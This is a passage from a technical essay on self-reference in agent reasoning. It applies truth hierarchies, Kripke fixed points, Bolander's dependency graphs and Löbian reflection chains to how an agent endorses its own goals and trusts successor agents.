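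A proof has finitely many lines, so it mentions only finitely many truth predicates. Any contradiction provable in the whole hierarchy would therefore be provable in some single Lₙ. That is impossible, because the axioms of Lₙ are all true together. Classical logic still applies because every sentence at every level has a truth value.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hierarchy whose grammar forbids applying Trueₙ to sentences of level n or higher, so nobody can write the liar sentence. But names of sentences are only numbers, so a designer may prefer to allow such applications and count them as false. *Truth and Dependence* (Jiang, 2025) works through this version. The diagonal lemma then supplies a sentence λ equivalent to ¬Trueₙ("λ"). Since λ contains Trueₙ, it has level n, so Trueₙ("λ") is false and λ is true. Only the next language can express that fact, as Trueₙ₊₁("λ"),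 which does not contradict ¬Trueₙ("λ").

Knowledge can have levels too. K₁ covers facts about the world, K₂ also covers facts about what the agent knows₁, and so on. Montague's proof then fails at the step that uses factivity, because a knower sentence built with Kₙ has level n, and factivity for Kₙ applies only to sentences of lower levels. *The Knowability Argument and the Syntactic Type-Theoretic Approach* (Rosenblatt, 2014) discusses attempts to use such levels against a different puzzle, the argument that if every truth can be known, then every truth is known.

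### The same hierarchy for goals

The hierarchy ranks each goal by the standard that the agent applies to it. A goal has level 0 if its standard contains no endorsement predicate, and level n if the highest endorsement predicate in its standard is Endorsedₙ. Endorsedₙ applies only to goals below level n, so Endorsed₁ applies only to goals of level 0. The delivery agent's four goals then have the following levels.

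| Goal | Standard, with numbers attached | Level | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | the order book lists g1 | 0 | endorsed₁ |
| g2 | the agent endorses₁ g1 | 1 | endorsed₂ |
| g3 | the agent endorsesₙ g3 | none | the agent cannot state it |
| g4 | the agent does not endorseₙ g4 | none | the agent cannot state it |

Any number the designer puts in the standard for g3 becomes g3's level, so the predicate does not apply to g3. The same is true of g4.

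A designer could use the lenient rule here as well and count Endorsedₙ as false of any goal too high for it. The agent would then reject g3 and endorse g4, both at level n+1. I doubt these verdicts are worth having, because the standard for g4 originally concerned the agent's verdict on g4, whereas the numbered standard concerns a lower-level verdict that was bound to be negative.

In the hierarchy, a new level never changes a verdict from an old one, so further reflection cannot overturn the verdicts on g1 and g2 as long as the order book and the standards stay the same. This stability does not extend to the self-certifying g3, but the agent never has to decide about it.

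The hierarchy needs a lowest level for this to work. Suppose an agent has an endless list of goals h₀, h₁, h₂, ... and endorses each goal if and only if it endorses none of the later ones. If it endorsed some hᵢ, it would endorse nothing after hᵢ. But then it would endorse nothing after hᵢ₊₁ either, so it would have to endorse hᵢ₊₁, which is a contradiction. So it can't endorse any of them, but then it has to endorse h₀. This is a goal version of a paradox that Stephen Yablo published in 1985, and no goal on the list refers back to itself. A hierarchy whose levels went down forever could include the list, since each goal would sit above all the later ones, but a hierarchy whose levels start at 0 excludes it.

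### What no level can express

An agent with levels can still criticise itself, but it has to say how far the criticism reaches. "Some of my goals are mistaken" becomes:

∃x (Goal(x) ∧ Level(x) < n ∧ ¬Endorsedₙ(x))

The middle condition is needed because the lenient rule would otherwise make the sentence true whenever the agent had a goal of level n or higher. With this condition, the agent can assert the sentence for n = 1, n = 2, and so on. But it cannot assert "none of my beliefs, at any level, is exempt from review", because expressing that belief would require a predicate that covers every level, including the belief's own.

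A defender can add a level above all the finite ones, and Kripke gives an example of why someone would want to. We can easily assert that snow is white, that this is true, that *this* is true, and so on, but to assert that all the statements in the series are true, we need a language above every finite level, which logicians call L_ω. Kripke found this first infinite level fairly manageable and the ones beyond it increasingly difficult, and complained in 1975 that the literature had defined the hierarchy only for finite levels. But the new sentence has level ω, so the predicate it uses does not cover it, and the agent has the same problem as before.

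I think most designers would say a better reply is that the agent can *follow* a policy it cannot state. They can build it to review every belief at the next level up, so that no belief permanently escapes review. That may be enough for an agent working alone, but it is less satisfactory if the agent has to reason from the policy, for instance to check that a successor has the same one.

The hierarchy also leaves the highest level in use unjudged. Suppose the agent's designers stop at Endorsed₅. Goals whose standards use Endorsed₅ have level 5, and no predicate that the agent possesses applies to them. Adding Endorsed₆ brings those goals under review and leaves the next ones out. The defender can fairly answer that every review has to stop somewhere, and that a person also judges by standards not currently in question. Still, the stopping point matters more for goals than for truth. A mistake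 in the top-level standards affects every verdict that depends on them, and the agent has no means of describing it as a mistake. The designers could judge the top level themselves, but then the agent's self-judgement relies on theirs. (Theories that vouch for one another in a chain raise the same difficulty, as does value learning when some goal about goals goes unexamined.)

### Two reviewers who judge each other

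Kripke's main argument against the hierarchy is that levels are often hard to assign, because the right level for a statement can depend on facts the speaker does not know.

Suppose an agent wants to assert that everything a reviewer has said about a shipment is false. It needs a truth predicate at a higher level than anything the reviewer said. But the reviewer may have said "the warehouse system told the truth about the driver", and the level of that statement depends on what the warehouse system said, and so on. If the agent picks too low a level, its assertion won't cover everything the reviewer said. Kripke concludes that a statement should be able to "seek its own level", depending on what the other party actually said. An agent that logs the level of each of its own beliefs can look up a high enough level for statements about those beliefs, but it has no such log for what others say.

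Two parties can also talk about each other's statements, and then no level is high enough. Reviewers A and B have each given four verdicts on parcels. A then adds a fifth, "Most of B's verdicts are wrong", and B adds "Most of A's verdicts are wrong". Each remark is about all five of the other reviewer's verdicts, including the other remark, so each would have to be at a higher level than the other, which is impossible.

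Yet the remarks can have perfectly clear answers:

| A's verdicts on parcels | B's verdicts on parcels | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 right, 1 wrong | 2 right, 2 wrong | B's remark is wrong, which makes A's right |
| 2 right, 2 wrong | 3 right, 1 wrong | A's remark is wrong, which makes B's right |
| 2 right, 2 wrong | 2 right, 2 wrong | one remark is right and the other wrong, but nothing settles which |

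In the first row, at least three of A's five verdicts are right whether or not A's remark is right, so B's remark is wrong. That gives B three wrong verdicts out of five, so A's remark is right. We had to settle B's remark before A's. In the second row the order is reversed, although both reviewers used the same words. Kripke's own theory, which has one truth predicate with gaps, gives the same results for the first two rows and leaves the third undecided. The third row isn't paradoxical, but it would be if B had said "Most of A's verdicts are *right*", which would create the same loop as the remarks of Jones and Nixon about Watergate.

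Confining each remark to verdicts on parcels, which all have level 0, removes the circle but changes what the reviewers are saying. In the first row, exactly half of B's parcel verdicts are wrong, so "Most of B's parcel verdicts are wrong" is false. A's original remark was right because it also counted B's misjudgement of A, which brought the wrong verdicts to a majority.

Some common complaints about the hierarchy matter less for artificial agents. Jiang objects that it departs too far from natural language, where people use a single word "true" for everything. That is a serious problem for a theory of English, but the designer of an artificial agent can choose its language. The case of the reviewers is a problem for the designer too, because two systems that audit each other may well need to assess each other's complete records.

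### Letting context set the level

One option is to keep the levels but stop writing them down. "True" then works a little like "here", a word that stays the same while the occasion of its use determines what it covers. Kripke suggests that Charles Parsons's "The Liar Paradox" (1974) may contain an argument of this kind, in which a speaker attaches an unspoken number to "true" and raises it on further reflection. Tyler Burge developed a full theory along these lines in 1979.

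In *Burge's Contextual Theory of Truth and the Super-Liar Paradox*, Leonard illustrates the liar paradox with a story. Someone who believes he is in Room 398 writes on the board, "There is no sentence written on the board in Room 399 which is true." He is actually in Room 399, and nothing else is written on the board. His sentence therefore refers to itself and is a liar sentence, so we conclude that it is not true. But then no sentence on that board is true, which is what he wrote, so it seems to be true.

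Burge accepts every step. The first conclusion uses "true" at some level i, and the sentence is not trueᵢ. The second uses it at a higher level k, and the sentence is trueₖ. The context changes between the two conclusions, though the sentence on the board stays the same. Gaifman (1992), in *Pointers to Truth*, gets a similar result by giving truth values to individual inscriptions of a sentence. If lines 1 and 2 of a page both read "The sentence on line 1 is not true", line 1 has no truth value and line 2 is true. An agent could use this to record a failed self-assessment and then comment on it in the same words.

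The usual objection to Burge is the "super-liar", a sentence that claims not to be true at *any* level. If it is true at some level, it is false. If it is true at none, its claim is correct, so by Burge's reasoning it should be true at a higher level. Burge anticipated this and replied, "Our theory is a theory of 'true', not 'true at a level'". The level numbers are a theorist's labels for how context affects the word "true". They aren't part of English, so a phrase like "any level" can't generalize over them. Leonard thinks this reply is not enough, because the person in Room 399 could have written that the sentence on the board "is not true, no matter how you judge it", which is ordinary English and seems to lead to the same problem.

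Whether or not Burge is right about English, his reply is hard to apply to an agent that must *compute* the level. People can leave the level to conversational context, but a program needs a procedure that takes a context and returns a number. If the agent cannot describe this procedure in its own language, it cannot inspect part of its own reasoning about truth. If it can, it will have a use for an expression such as "true at the level that my procedure returns", and if such an expression worked for every level, it would bring back the super-liar. The agent could restrict the expression to levels up to a fixed limit, but that would be Tarski's hierarchy again.

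The procedure may also require facts that aren't available. The writer in Room 399 did not know which room he was in. With the two reviewers, the agent has to count the verdicts on parcels before it can tell which remark to place higher, so it does most of the evaluation without the levels it was supposed to use. Kripke notes a related risk. Fixing levels in advance guarantees that unlucky facts never make a statement paradoxical, and this guarantee is lost when levels aren't fixed in advance.

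### Keeping one predicate and restricting the principles

A designer can avoid levels on the predicate by restricting the sentences to which factivity, introspection and the other principles apply. The agent then keeps a single K for "I know" and can write down any sentence that uses it, including the knower sentence.

Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved the first important result of this kind in 1988. Their *regular* sentences are built from ordinary facts using "not", "and", "every" and K, where K applies only to the name of a regular sentence, never to a variable. They showed that the principles behind Montague's theorem are consistent with arithmetic if they cover only regular sentences, and so are those behind Thomason's. The agent can then reason freely about "I know that I do not know that the striped block is on the white one". But it has no principles for "there is something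 Bill knows and I do not", because that sentence generalises over knowledge. Bolander observes that an agent that needs only regular sentences might as well use a modal operator, and des Rivières and Levesque's proof itself works by translating from a modal logic.

Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus extended the result in 1998 by adding variables that range over propositions, so that the principles also cover sentences like "the system says only what it takes to be true". A predicate P is supposed to pick out the sentences over which these variables range, but Bolander points out that the axioms don't require P to apply to anything. If it applies to nothing, every claim about "all propositions" is trivially true, and the theorem as stated follows almost immediately from the earlier one. Morreau and Kraus clearly intended more, and P does apply to sentences in the model they constructed.

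Bolander's own method is to draw a *dependency graph*. Each sentence is a point, with arrows to the sentences that determine its truth value. There is an arrow from "not φ" to φ, from "φ and ψ" to each of its parts, from "every x is such that ..." to each of its instances, and from K("φ") to φ. A sentence is self-referential if a path of arrows leads from it back to itself. The four goals make a very small graph of this kind:

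- g2 → g1, where the path ends because the order book settles g1;
- g3 → g3;
- g4 → g4.

The graph shows that g3 and g4 depend on themselves, but not which is self-certifying and which is self-defeating, because it represents only what depends on what.

If no path goes on forever, every sentence gets a truth value from the bottom up, and there is no paradox. Most arrows lead to a simpler sentence, so a path made only of these must end. The exceptions are the arrows from K("φ") to φ, since a short name can stand for a sentence of any length, so every endless path uses infinitely many of them. A designer can therefore make the principles consistent by removing enough of the K arrows, which means no longer requiring the principles to hold for the sentences those arrows point to.

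Bolander first shows that the principles can cover every sentence in which K applies to a variable only inside quotation marks. This covers more than the regular sentences, but the boundary is strange. It includes "Ole knows that Bill knows everything Sue knows about cool jazz" but not "Bill knows everything Sue knows about cool jazz". Adding even one sentence from outside the boundary creates a loop in the graph.

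Bolander's stronger theorem avoids this by ignoring arrows that make no difference. In a *protected* sentence, K applies to a variable only under a condition that limits the variable to regular sentences. Such a condition can repair the robot's remark "I know nothing about a striped block", which was itself about the striped block. The robot can instead say that it knows no *K-free* sentence about the block, where a K-free sentence is one that does not mention knowledge. This removes the loop, because the new remark mentions knowledge and so is not one of the sentences it describes. But the remark is still false, since the robot knows that the striped block is either on the floor or not on the floor. Bolander therefore limits the remark further, to simple facts such as "the striped block is on the floor" and their negations.

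All the principles, including perfect introspection and even the full T-schema, are consistent when they cover only protected sentences. This lets an introspective agent keep quite a lot:

| The agent can reason with | The agent cannot reason with |
|---|---|
| "None of my regular beliefs contradict each other" | "None of my beliefs contradict each other" |
| "It is common knowledge that we attack at dawn" | common knowledge of sentences that themselves generalise over knowledge |
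| "I know no simple facts about Malaysia" | "I know nothing at all about Malaysia" |

By analogy, an agent could reason with "some of my goals are mistaken" if it limited the claim to goals whose standards do not generalise over its own endorsements. This approach helps less with the two reviewers. They can still make their remarks about each other, but each remark covers a record that includes a sweeping verdict, so the principles do not apply, and the agent cannot use them to work out that B's remark is wrong, even when we can easily see this from the numbers. Kripke had argued that no test of wording can exclude the paradoxical sentences and keep all the harmless ones, and Bolander's restriction does exclude some harmless ones.

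Bolander also remarks that the protected sentences bring back something like levels, since they generalise only over the regular sentences beneath them. There is little room to relax this restriction, because the theorem fails if protected sentences may generalise over all the sentences that the weaker theorem covers. Largest possible consistent sets of instances exist, but Vann McGee proved in 1992 that no computer program could list the axioms of one. A designer therefore has to choose a smaller set sufficient for the agent's work.

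## Trust passed down a hierarchy of theories

In Tarski's hierarchy, each language gets its truth predicate from the level above. A theory can get a statement of its soundness from above in the same way. Start with a theory T₀ that the designers already accept, such as PA. T₁ adds the soundness schema for T₀, T₂ adds the soundness schema for T₁, and so on:

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + every statement of the form □ₙφ → φ

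Here □ₙφ means "Tₙ proves φ". Löb's theorem does not rule out these schemas, because each concerns a weaker theory than the one that contains it. If T₀ proves only truths, the axioms T₁ adds are true, so T₁ also proves only truths. The same argument works for every later theory.

### Five generations and then none

Suppose the delivery agent reasons in T₅ and can install a successor that has the same goal G but reasons in T₄ and acts only on proofs in T₄. The argument that failed for an equally strong successor now works, because the step from "T₄ proves that this action serves G" to "this action serves G" is one of T₅'s axioms. (If there are infinitely many possible actions, it needs the *uniform* schema, "for every number k, if T₄ proves φ(k), then φ(k)", which covers them all in one statement. From here on, each theory adds the uniform version.)

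Installing a further successor is just another action, so the T₄ agent can approve a T₃ agent by the same argument, and so on down to T₀, for five replacements in all. T₀ contains no soundness schema, so the T₀ agent cannot approve a successor in this way. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) start from T₇, get seven rewrites, and do not find this very satisfactory. Each generation also loses theorems. For example, T₅ proves that T₄ is consistent, but no such proof exists in T₄, so a T₄ agent could not find one even with a faster computer.

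Fallenstein and Soares relax the rule that an agent may act only on proof that its goal will be met. Their agent has a fallback policy, which might be to do nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. This lets the agent be uncertain about the world, but to approve a successor of the same design, it must still infer that a statement is true from the fact that the successor has proved it.

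Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a related design, has a worse problem. It rewrites itself only if it proves that the rewrite is better than carrying on as it is, so its fallback is its own continued operation. If its theory were inconsistent, its later self could "prove" that any policy was a good one, and might happen to pick the best. The machine cannot rule this out, because it cannot prove that its theory is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it cannot prove any action strictly better than the fallback.

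### Climbing past the finite levels

The designers can postpone the end by starting higher in the hierarchy. The theory T_ω contains everything in T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. The next theory adds the soundness schema for T_ω, and the sequence continues through the *ordinals*, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. Turing introduced sequences of this kind in *Systems of logic based on ordinals* (1939). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), he aimed to overcome the incompleteness that Gödel had discovered.

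The plan succeeds in one sense. Turing showed that every true Π₁ statement, meaning one of the form "every number passes this mechanical check", has a proof at some level. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) recounts that Turing conjectured the same for all truths of arithmetic, and that Solomon Feferman proved it in 1962 for sequences that add the uniform schema. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* states that every such truth has a proof at some level below ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

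But this doesn't give an agent a way to find out what is true. An agent can use an infinite level only through a program that lists the levels below it, and Turing's proof builds the answer into the choice of program. For the claim "every number passes test P", the program lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on while the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on keep passing. If a number fails, the program lists X⁺, where X is the union of all the theories it lists and X⁺ is X plus the statement that X is consistent. (The diagonal lemma makes this circular instruction possible.) So if some number fails, X contains X⁺, which means X proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. Arithmetic can prove this implication, and X⁺ includes the statement that X is consistent, so X⁺ proves that every number passes.

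If the claim is true, X is T_ω, and X⁺ is genuinely one step above it. But knowing that the program lists a genuine ascending sequence requires knowing that every number passes, which was the original question. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) makes the general point that there are routes through the ordinals along which the theories eventually prove every truth of arithmetic, but identifying such a route is harder than identifying the truths.

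Each successor must reason at a lower level than its predecessor, and no sequence of ordinals can descend forever. An agent that reasons in T_ω has the soundness schema for every finite level, so it can approve a successor at any finite level. If it picks level one million, the line reaches T₀ after at most a million more replacements. Starting at ω·2 allows a second free choice of finite level, and higher ordinals allow more. The designers then don't have to fix the number of generations in advance, but it is always finite.

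### Chains without a bottom

What if there were no lowest theory? Reverse the numbering, so that each theory contains the soundness schema for the next one, and let the sequence run forever:

Uₙ = PA + every statement of the form □ₙ₊₁φ → φ

Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof that exactly one sequence of theories fits the definition, even though it looks circular because each theory depends on the next. But every theory in that sequence is inconsistent. Let S be the statement "for every n, Uₙ proves ⊥".

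1. Suppose PA proves S. Each Uₙ contains PA, so Uₙ proves S, and in particular it proves that Uₙ₊₁ proves ⊥.
2. Uₙ contains □ₙ₊₁⊥ → ⊥, so Uₙ proves ⊥.
3. This holds for every n, so S is true.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves "if PA proves S, then S". By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

Turning Tarski's hierarchy upside down fails for the same reason. The post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* points out that if each truth predicate covers the sentences whose own truth predicates all have higher numbers, each theory can use its predicate to prove the next theory sound.

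A designer can exploit a gap in the argument. Step 4 works because PA can prove, for all n at once, that Uₙ has its soundness axioms. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) cites the relevant theorem, by Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. A computer can list an endless sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next consistent, but PA cannot prove of any such sequence that every theory in it does so.

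Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first construction in their 2013 paper uses this gap. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC", and make the new axioms conditional on it:

Uₙ = PA + every statement of the form ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ)

If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove ψ(n) for any particular n by checking n. Uₙ therefore proves the whole soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁, so an agent that reasons in Uₙ can approve one that reasons in Uₙ₊₁, and so on forever. Every agent in the line reasons in a theory at least as strong as PA. But PA cannot prove the single statement that ψ(n) holds for every n, so the argument above fails at step 4.

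To prove that U₀ is consistent, suppose, inside ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. The condition fails at n, so Uₙ is PA, Uₙ₋₁ is PA plus its soundness schema, and U₀ is level n of an ordinary hierarchy, which ZFC proves consistent. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then U₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if U₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent". If U₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that it is, and so would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if ZFC is consistent. Łełyk and Walsh describe a very similar sequence by the logician Albert Visser.

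Yet Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that the theories are unsound. Running the four-step argument again with "ZFC is inconsistent" in place of ⊥ gives a false theorem. If ψ(n) is false, then ZFC is inconsistent and there is nothing more to show. If ψ(n) is true, the soundness schema lets Uₙ infer "ZFC is inconsistent" from "Uₙ₊₁ proves that ZFC is inconsistent". This time the argument does not require a general proof of ψ(n) in PA, so Löb's theorem applies. Every agent in the line therefore believes that ZFC is inconsistent. In effect, each agent believes that it is part of an ordinary finite descent, which will end when the contradiction appears.

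The second construction, *parametric polymorphism*, keeps one theory for every generation. Add to PA a symbol κ for an unspecified number, and let the resulting theory P contain every statement of this form, where □ now stands for provability in P itself:

□φ(κ) → (κ > 0 → φ(κ−1))

So P can rely on its own proofs, but κ drops by one each time it does. We can show that P is consistent by induction on κ. If κ = 0, the new axioms are trivially true, so every theorem of P holds. If every theorem holds for κ = k, then the axioms hold for κ = k+1, and so do the theorems.

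Suppose the agent acts only if P proves that the parcel will stay undamaged for the next κ steps, and its successor takes over after one step under the same rule. The agent can infer that the parcel will stay undamaged for κ−1 steps under the successor. With the present step, that makes the κ steps the rule requires. Since κ could have been any number, an observer can conclude that the parcel will stay undamaged for any number of steps, but the agent can't conclude this because κ occurs in the axioms it reasons from.

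Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote that their techniques avoid the obstacle but only partly address the underlying puzzles of rational coherence. In the first construction, the agents' trust depends on a false belief, and none of them trusts its own theory. In the second, an agent can approve an exact copy of itself only after subtracting one from a number that has nothing to do with deliveries, and the scheme does not directly accommodate a goal without a time limit.

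### The button that nobody presses

An agent that trusts its successors too much can fall into the procrastination paradox, like the delivery agent that put off its delivery forever. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, the agent's only goal is for someone to press a button, no matter when. If the agent waits, its next self will either press the button or find an argument that someone will press it later, so waiting seems fine. Every later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

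An agent needs little self-trust to fall into the procrastination paradox. Let B be "someone presses the button at some time". The agent only has to infer B from "my next self has proved B", which requires a single instance of the soundness schema for its own theory. An agent that reasons in ZFC lacks this instance, so it cannot justify waiting and has to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the paradox, and warn that a way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. They also report that an early system that used probabilities instead of proofs had nearly the same paradox.

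The post *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* contains the objection that the agent's reasoning is a mistake about recursion. The agent proves an inductive step, "if a later agent will see to it, I need not", but has no base case. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds a countdown into the line of successors, some agent has to press the button. This diagnosis seems right, and the ordinary hierarchy is such a countdown. But the hierarchy also limits the number of generations, which the endless chains were meant to avoid.

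Another option is to keep the chain endless and trust successors about fewer things. Fallenstein's theories do this:

Vₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → "Vₙ₊₁ is consistent")

These theories are sound as long as ZFC is consistent, and each can prove that any Π₁ statement the next one proves is true. If Vₙ₊₁ proved "every number passes test P" when some number fails, it could also prove that this number fails by checking it, so it would be inconsistent. "The world is never destroyed" is a Π₁ statement if a computer can check, for each time t, whether the world still exists at t. An agent with that goal can therefore approve successors forever. "Someone presses the button at some time" is not a Π₁ statement, because no finite check can refute it.

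| Theories in the line | What a proof by the successor establishes | What happens to the button |
|---|---|---|
| T₅ down to T₀ | any statement | the agents may wait five times, and then the T₀ agent presses it |
| Uₙ, with the condition ψ(n) | any statement | every agent waits |
| Vₙ | Π₁ statements | an agent waits only if it has some other proof of B, and the proof is right because Vₙ is sound |

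Trust in Π₁ statements covers more than avoiding disasters. Fallenstein and Soares apply it to an agent that maximises a weighted sum of future rewards, where later rewards get less weight and the weights have a finite total. After enough steps, the remaining weights are too small to make much difference. The claim "this action does at least as well as the fallback" is therefore equivalent to saying that a condition holds for every finite stretch of time, and a computer can check the condition for any one stretch. The result doesn't cover the button agent, because that agent gives no less weight to outcomes that come later.

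This trust can extend only so far along an endless chain. A theory is *2-consistent* if it is consistent with all true statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that ...", where a computer can check the rest. Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved that no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh show that sequences too complicated for a program to list can avoid this limit, depending on how one describes them, but a line of machines could not use those sequences. So a designer who wants sound theories and unlimited generations has to accept that each agent will trust its successor only about fairly simple statements.

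### Why delegating action is harder than delegating thought

Weaver calls the problem of the machine and its theorem-proving assistant *naturalistic trust*. In his solution, the machine infers from the assistant's report that the reported sentence is assertible, and his *box rule* lets the machine act on that. The rule is safer than simply ignoring the word "provable", because the machine can infer "assertible" from "provable" but not the reverse, and it cannot move a whole conditional inside "it is assertible that".

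That second restriction makes it hard for the machine to hand over the acting as well. The machine judges only one finished conclusion from the assistant, but before installing a successor that acts independently, it has to affirm every judgement the successor might make. Suppose both act only on a proof of "if I do this, then G". The machine can show that if it installs the successor, then G will be *assertible*. But its rule requires "if I install it, then G", and the box rule would help only if the whole conditional were assertible. The designers could relax the requirement to "if I do this, then G is assertible". But a successor with the relaxed rule guarantees only that G is assertible, so the machine can conclude only that it is assertible that G is assertible, which is one layer short of what the relaxed rule requires.

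Weaver's simplest remedy is to have the second agent only prove theorems, which the first agent then acts on. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean barring it from changing part of its source code. The suggestion is practical, but it does not address the case that motivated the discussion.

Weaver also offers a construction for successors that do act. The first agent must prove that its action makes G assertible with κ₁ layers of "it is assertible that", the second agent needs κ₂ layers, and so on. Each κ is one more than the next. Relying on the successor's proof adds one layer to κ₂, which gives κ₁, so the first agent can approve the second, provided it can show that the second will do something. All the agents use the same theory. The axioms relating the κs create no contradiction, because any proof uses only finitely many of them, and ordinary whole numbers can satisfy any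 finite set of them, even though an endless sequence of whole numbers can't decrease by one each time. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number.

This is close in spirit to parametric polymorphism and seems no more natural. Weaver assumes without proof that the results about assertibility carry over to the larger theory, and he admits that the agents' standards for acting do not obey his box rule. He says the 2013 constructions also have a "nonstandard flavor" and doubts that the problem has a standard solution unless someone changes the question.

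### Soundness as a belief about meaning

The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* tries to reframe the question around what a theory's symbols refer to. A formal theory is a set of symbols with rules for manipulating them. Its sentences are true or false only under a *semantic map*, which links the symbols to things in the world, so the theory's soundness depends on that map. A chess program whose rules omit castling can follow them perfectly and still be wrong about which moves are legal. No theory can guarantee from within that its symbols fit the world. The post compares this to David Hume's problem of induction, which is that logic alone cannot justify our expectations about the results of our actions.

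On this view, an agent that acts on its own reasoning already believes, outside its theory L, that L is sound under its semantic map. This belief covers every proof in L, including proofs by another agent. The agent holds the belief tentatively rather than proving it, tests it against experience, and revises its theory or its semantic map when the results are bad.

A critic replied below the post that this only moves the problem. An agent that uses theory L and holds the outside belief that L is sound is in effect using a stronger system, L′. It can trust agents that use only L, but not agents that, like itself, also hold the outside belief. In the terms above, the agent has moved up from T₀ to T₁. The author answered that the first agent needs to trust only the second agent's proofs in L and can ignore whatever else the second agent believes.

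That answer works for one generation. If the second agent may act only on proofs in L, the first can use its outside belief to approve it. But the second cannot approve a successor of the same kind, because L does not prove that L is sound. If the first agent must also justify its actions in L, it cannot approve even the second. The author's other defence is that the semantic map does not describe itself, so L cannot even express its own soundness. The critic accepted this for L, but pointed out that Tarski's method gives a stronger language that can express L's soundness, and the regress starts again with that language.

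The critic also complained that the post never describes an agent different from the one Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied. When asked, the author said that the outside belief does not change the agent's reasoning. If so, the agent will refuse the same harmless replacement that theirs does.

The post makes a stronger argument about the value of a proof of soundness. An unsound theory might also prove itself sound, so an agent has to start by relying on something it has not proved. A designer could build that reliance into the agent's behaviour with a rule such as "act on any proof in L, whoever found it". This rule solves the problem of the assistant, and the post's own example of success is an agent that delegates the search for proofs. But to delegate action, the agent has to draw a conclusion about proofs that nobody has found yet, and the rule covers only finished proofs.

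## Fixed points: one truth predicate with gaps

In a hierarchy, the agent cannot evaluate the highest level, and somebody has to assign the levels. Kripke's theory gives the agent a single truth predicate that applies even to sentences containing it, and avoids the liar paradox by leaving some sentences *undecided*, meaning neither true nor false. The facts then determine which sentences are decided and in how many steps.

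### Combining undecided sentences

Kripke mostly uses the *strong Kleene* rules, named after the logician Stephen Kleene. A compound sentence gets a verdict as soon as the verdicts on its parts are enough to fix one. These are the cases that go beyond classical logic:

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | undecided | false | undecided | true |
| false | undecided | true | false | undecided |
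| undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |

An "every" sentence works like a long "and", so one false instance makes it false. A "some" sentence works like a long "or". Kripke denies that "undecided" is a third truth value and compares an undecided sentence to an input for which a function has no value.

### Verdicts in stages

Someone might be taught the word "true" with one instruction: call a sentence true when you would assert it, and deny that it is true when you would deny it. At first the instruction helps only with sentences like "snow is white". But if yesterday's paper printed "snow is white", then once the learner has called it true, they can assert "Some sentence in yesterday's paper is true", and then call this new sentence true too.

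Kripke's formal version uses two lists, one of sentences that count as true and one of sentences that count as false. An operation uses the two lists to interpret "true", evaluates every sentence in the language by the Kleene rules, and returns two new lists. A *fixed point* is a pair of lists that the operation returns unchanged. In a fixed point, φ and True("φ") are both true, both false, or both without a truth value.

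For goals, one list holds the endorsed ones and the other holds the rejected ones, and the operation evaluates each goal's standard. The delivery agent starts with both lists empty.

| Stage | g1 (in the order book) | g2 (if it endorses g1) | g3 (if it endorses g3) | g4 (if it does not endorse g4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 1 | endorsed | undecided | undecided | undecided |
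| 2 | endorsed | endorsed | undecided | undecided |
| 3 | endorsed | endorsed | undecided | undecided |

The order book settles g1 at stage 1. The standard for g2 can be evaluated only once g1 is settled, so g2 is settled at stage 2. The standard for g3 depends on the verdict on g3 itself, so g3 stays undecided. The standard for g4 is the negation of an undecided sentence, so it stays undecided too. Stage 3 settles nothing new, so the process has reached a fixed point.

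A sentence that gets a verdict at one stage keeps it at every later stage. Under the Kleene rules, replacing an undecided part with a true or false one may settle an undecided compound, but it never changes a compound that already had a verdict. So adding sentences to the input lists never removes any from the output lists. This property is called *monotonicity*. Stage 1 extends stage 0 because stage 0 is empty. By monotonicity, applying the operation to both gives a stage 2 that extends stage 1, and the same argument works for every later stage.

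Some sentences get a truth value only after infinitely many stages. "Snow is white", "'Snow is white' is true" and so on each take one more stage than the last, so "Everything in this series is true" cannot get a truth value until all of them have one. Kripke adds a stage after all the finite ones, which combines all the truth values assigned so far, and the process continues from there. In Tarski's hierarchy, the same sentence required a new language above every finite level.

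The process has to stop, because each stage that changes anything decides at least one undecided sentence, and there are more ordinals than sentences. It stops at the *least fixed point*, whose verdicts appear in every other fixed point. This is because any fixed point extends the empty stage 0, and if it extends some stage, it also extends the next one, since the operation is monotonic and leaves the fixed point unchanged.

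A sentence is *grounded* if it has a verdict in the least fixed point. The stage at which it gets that verdict depends on the facts. If all the driver's statements are false and get their verdicts at stages 2, 4 and 13, then "None of the driver's statements is true" gets its verdict at stage 14. If the statement from stage 2 had been true, that sentence would have gotten its verdict at stage 3. The two reviewers' remarks about each other's records get their verdicts the same way, in whichever order the parcel verdicts require.

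### Other fixed points

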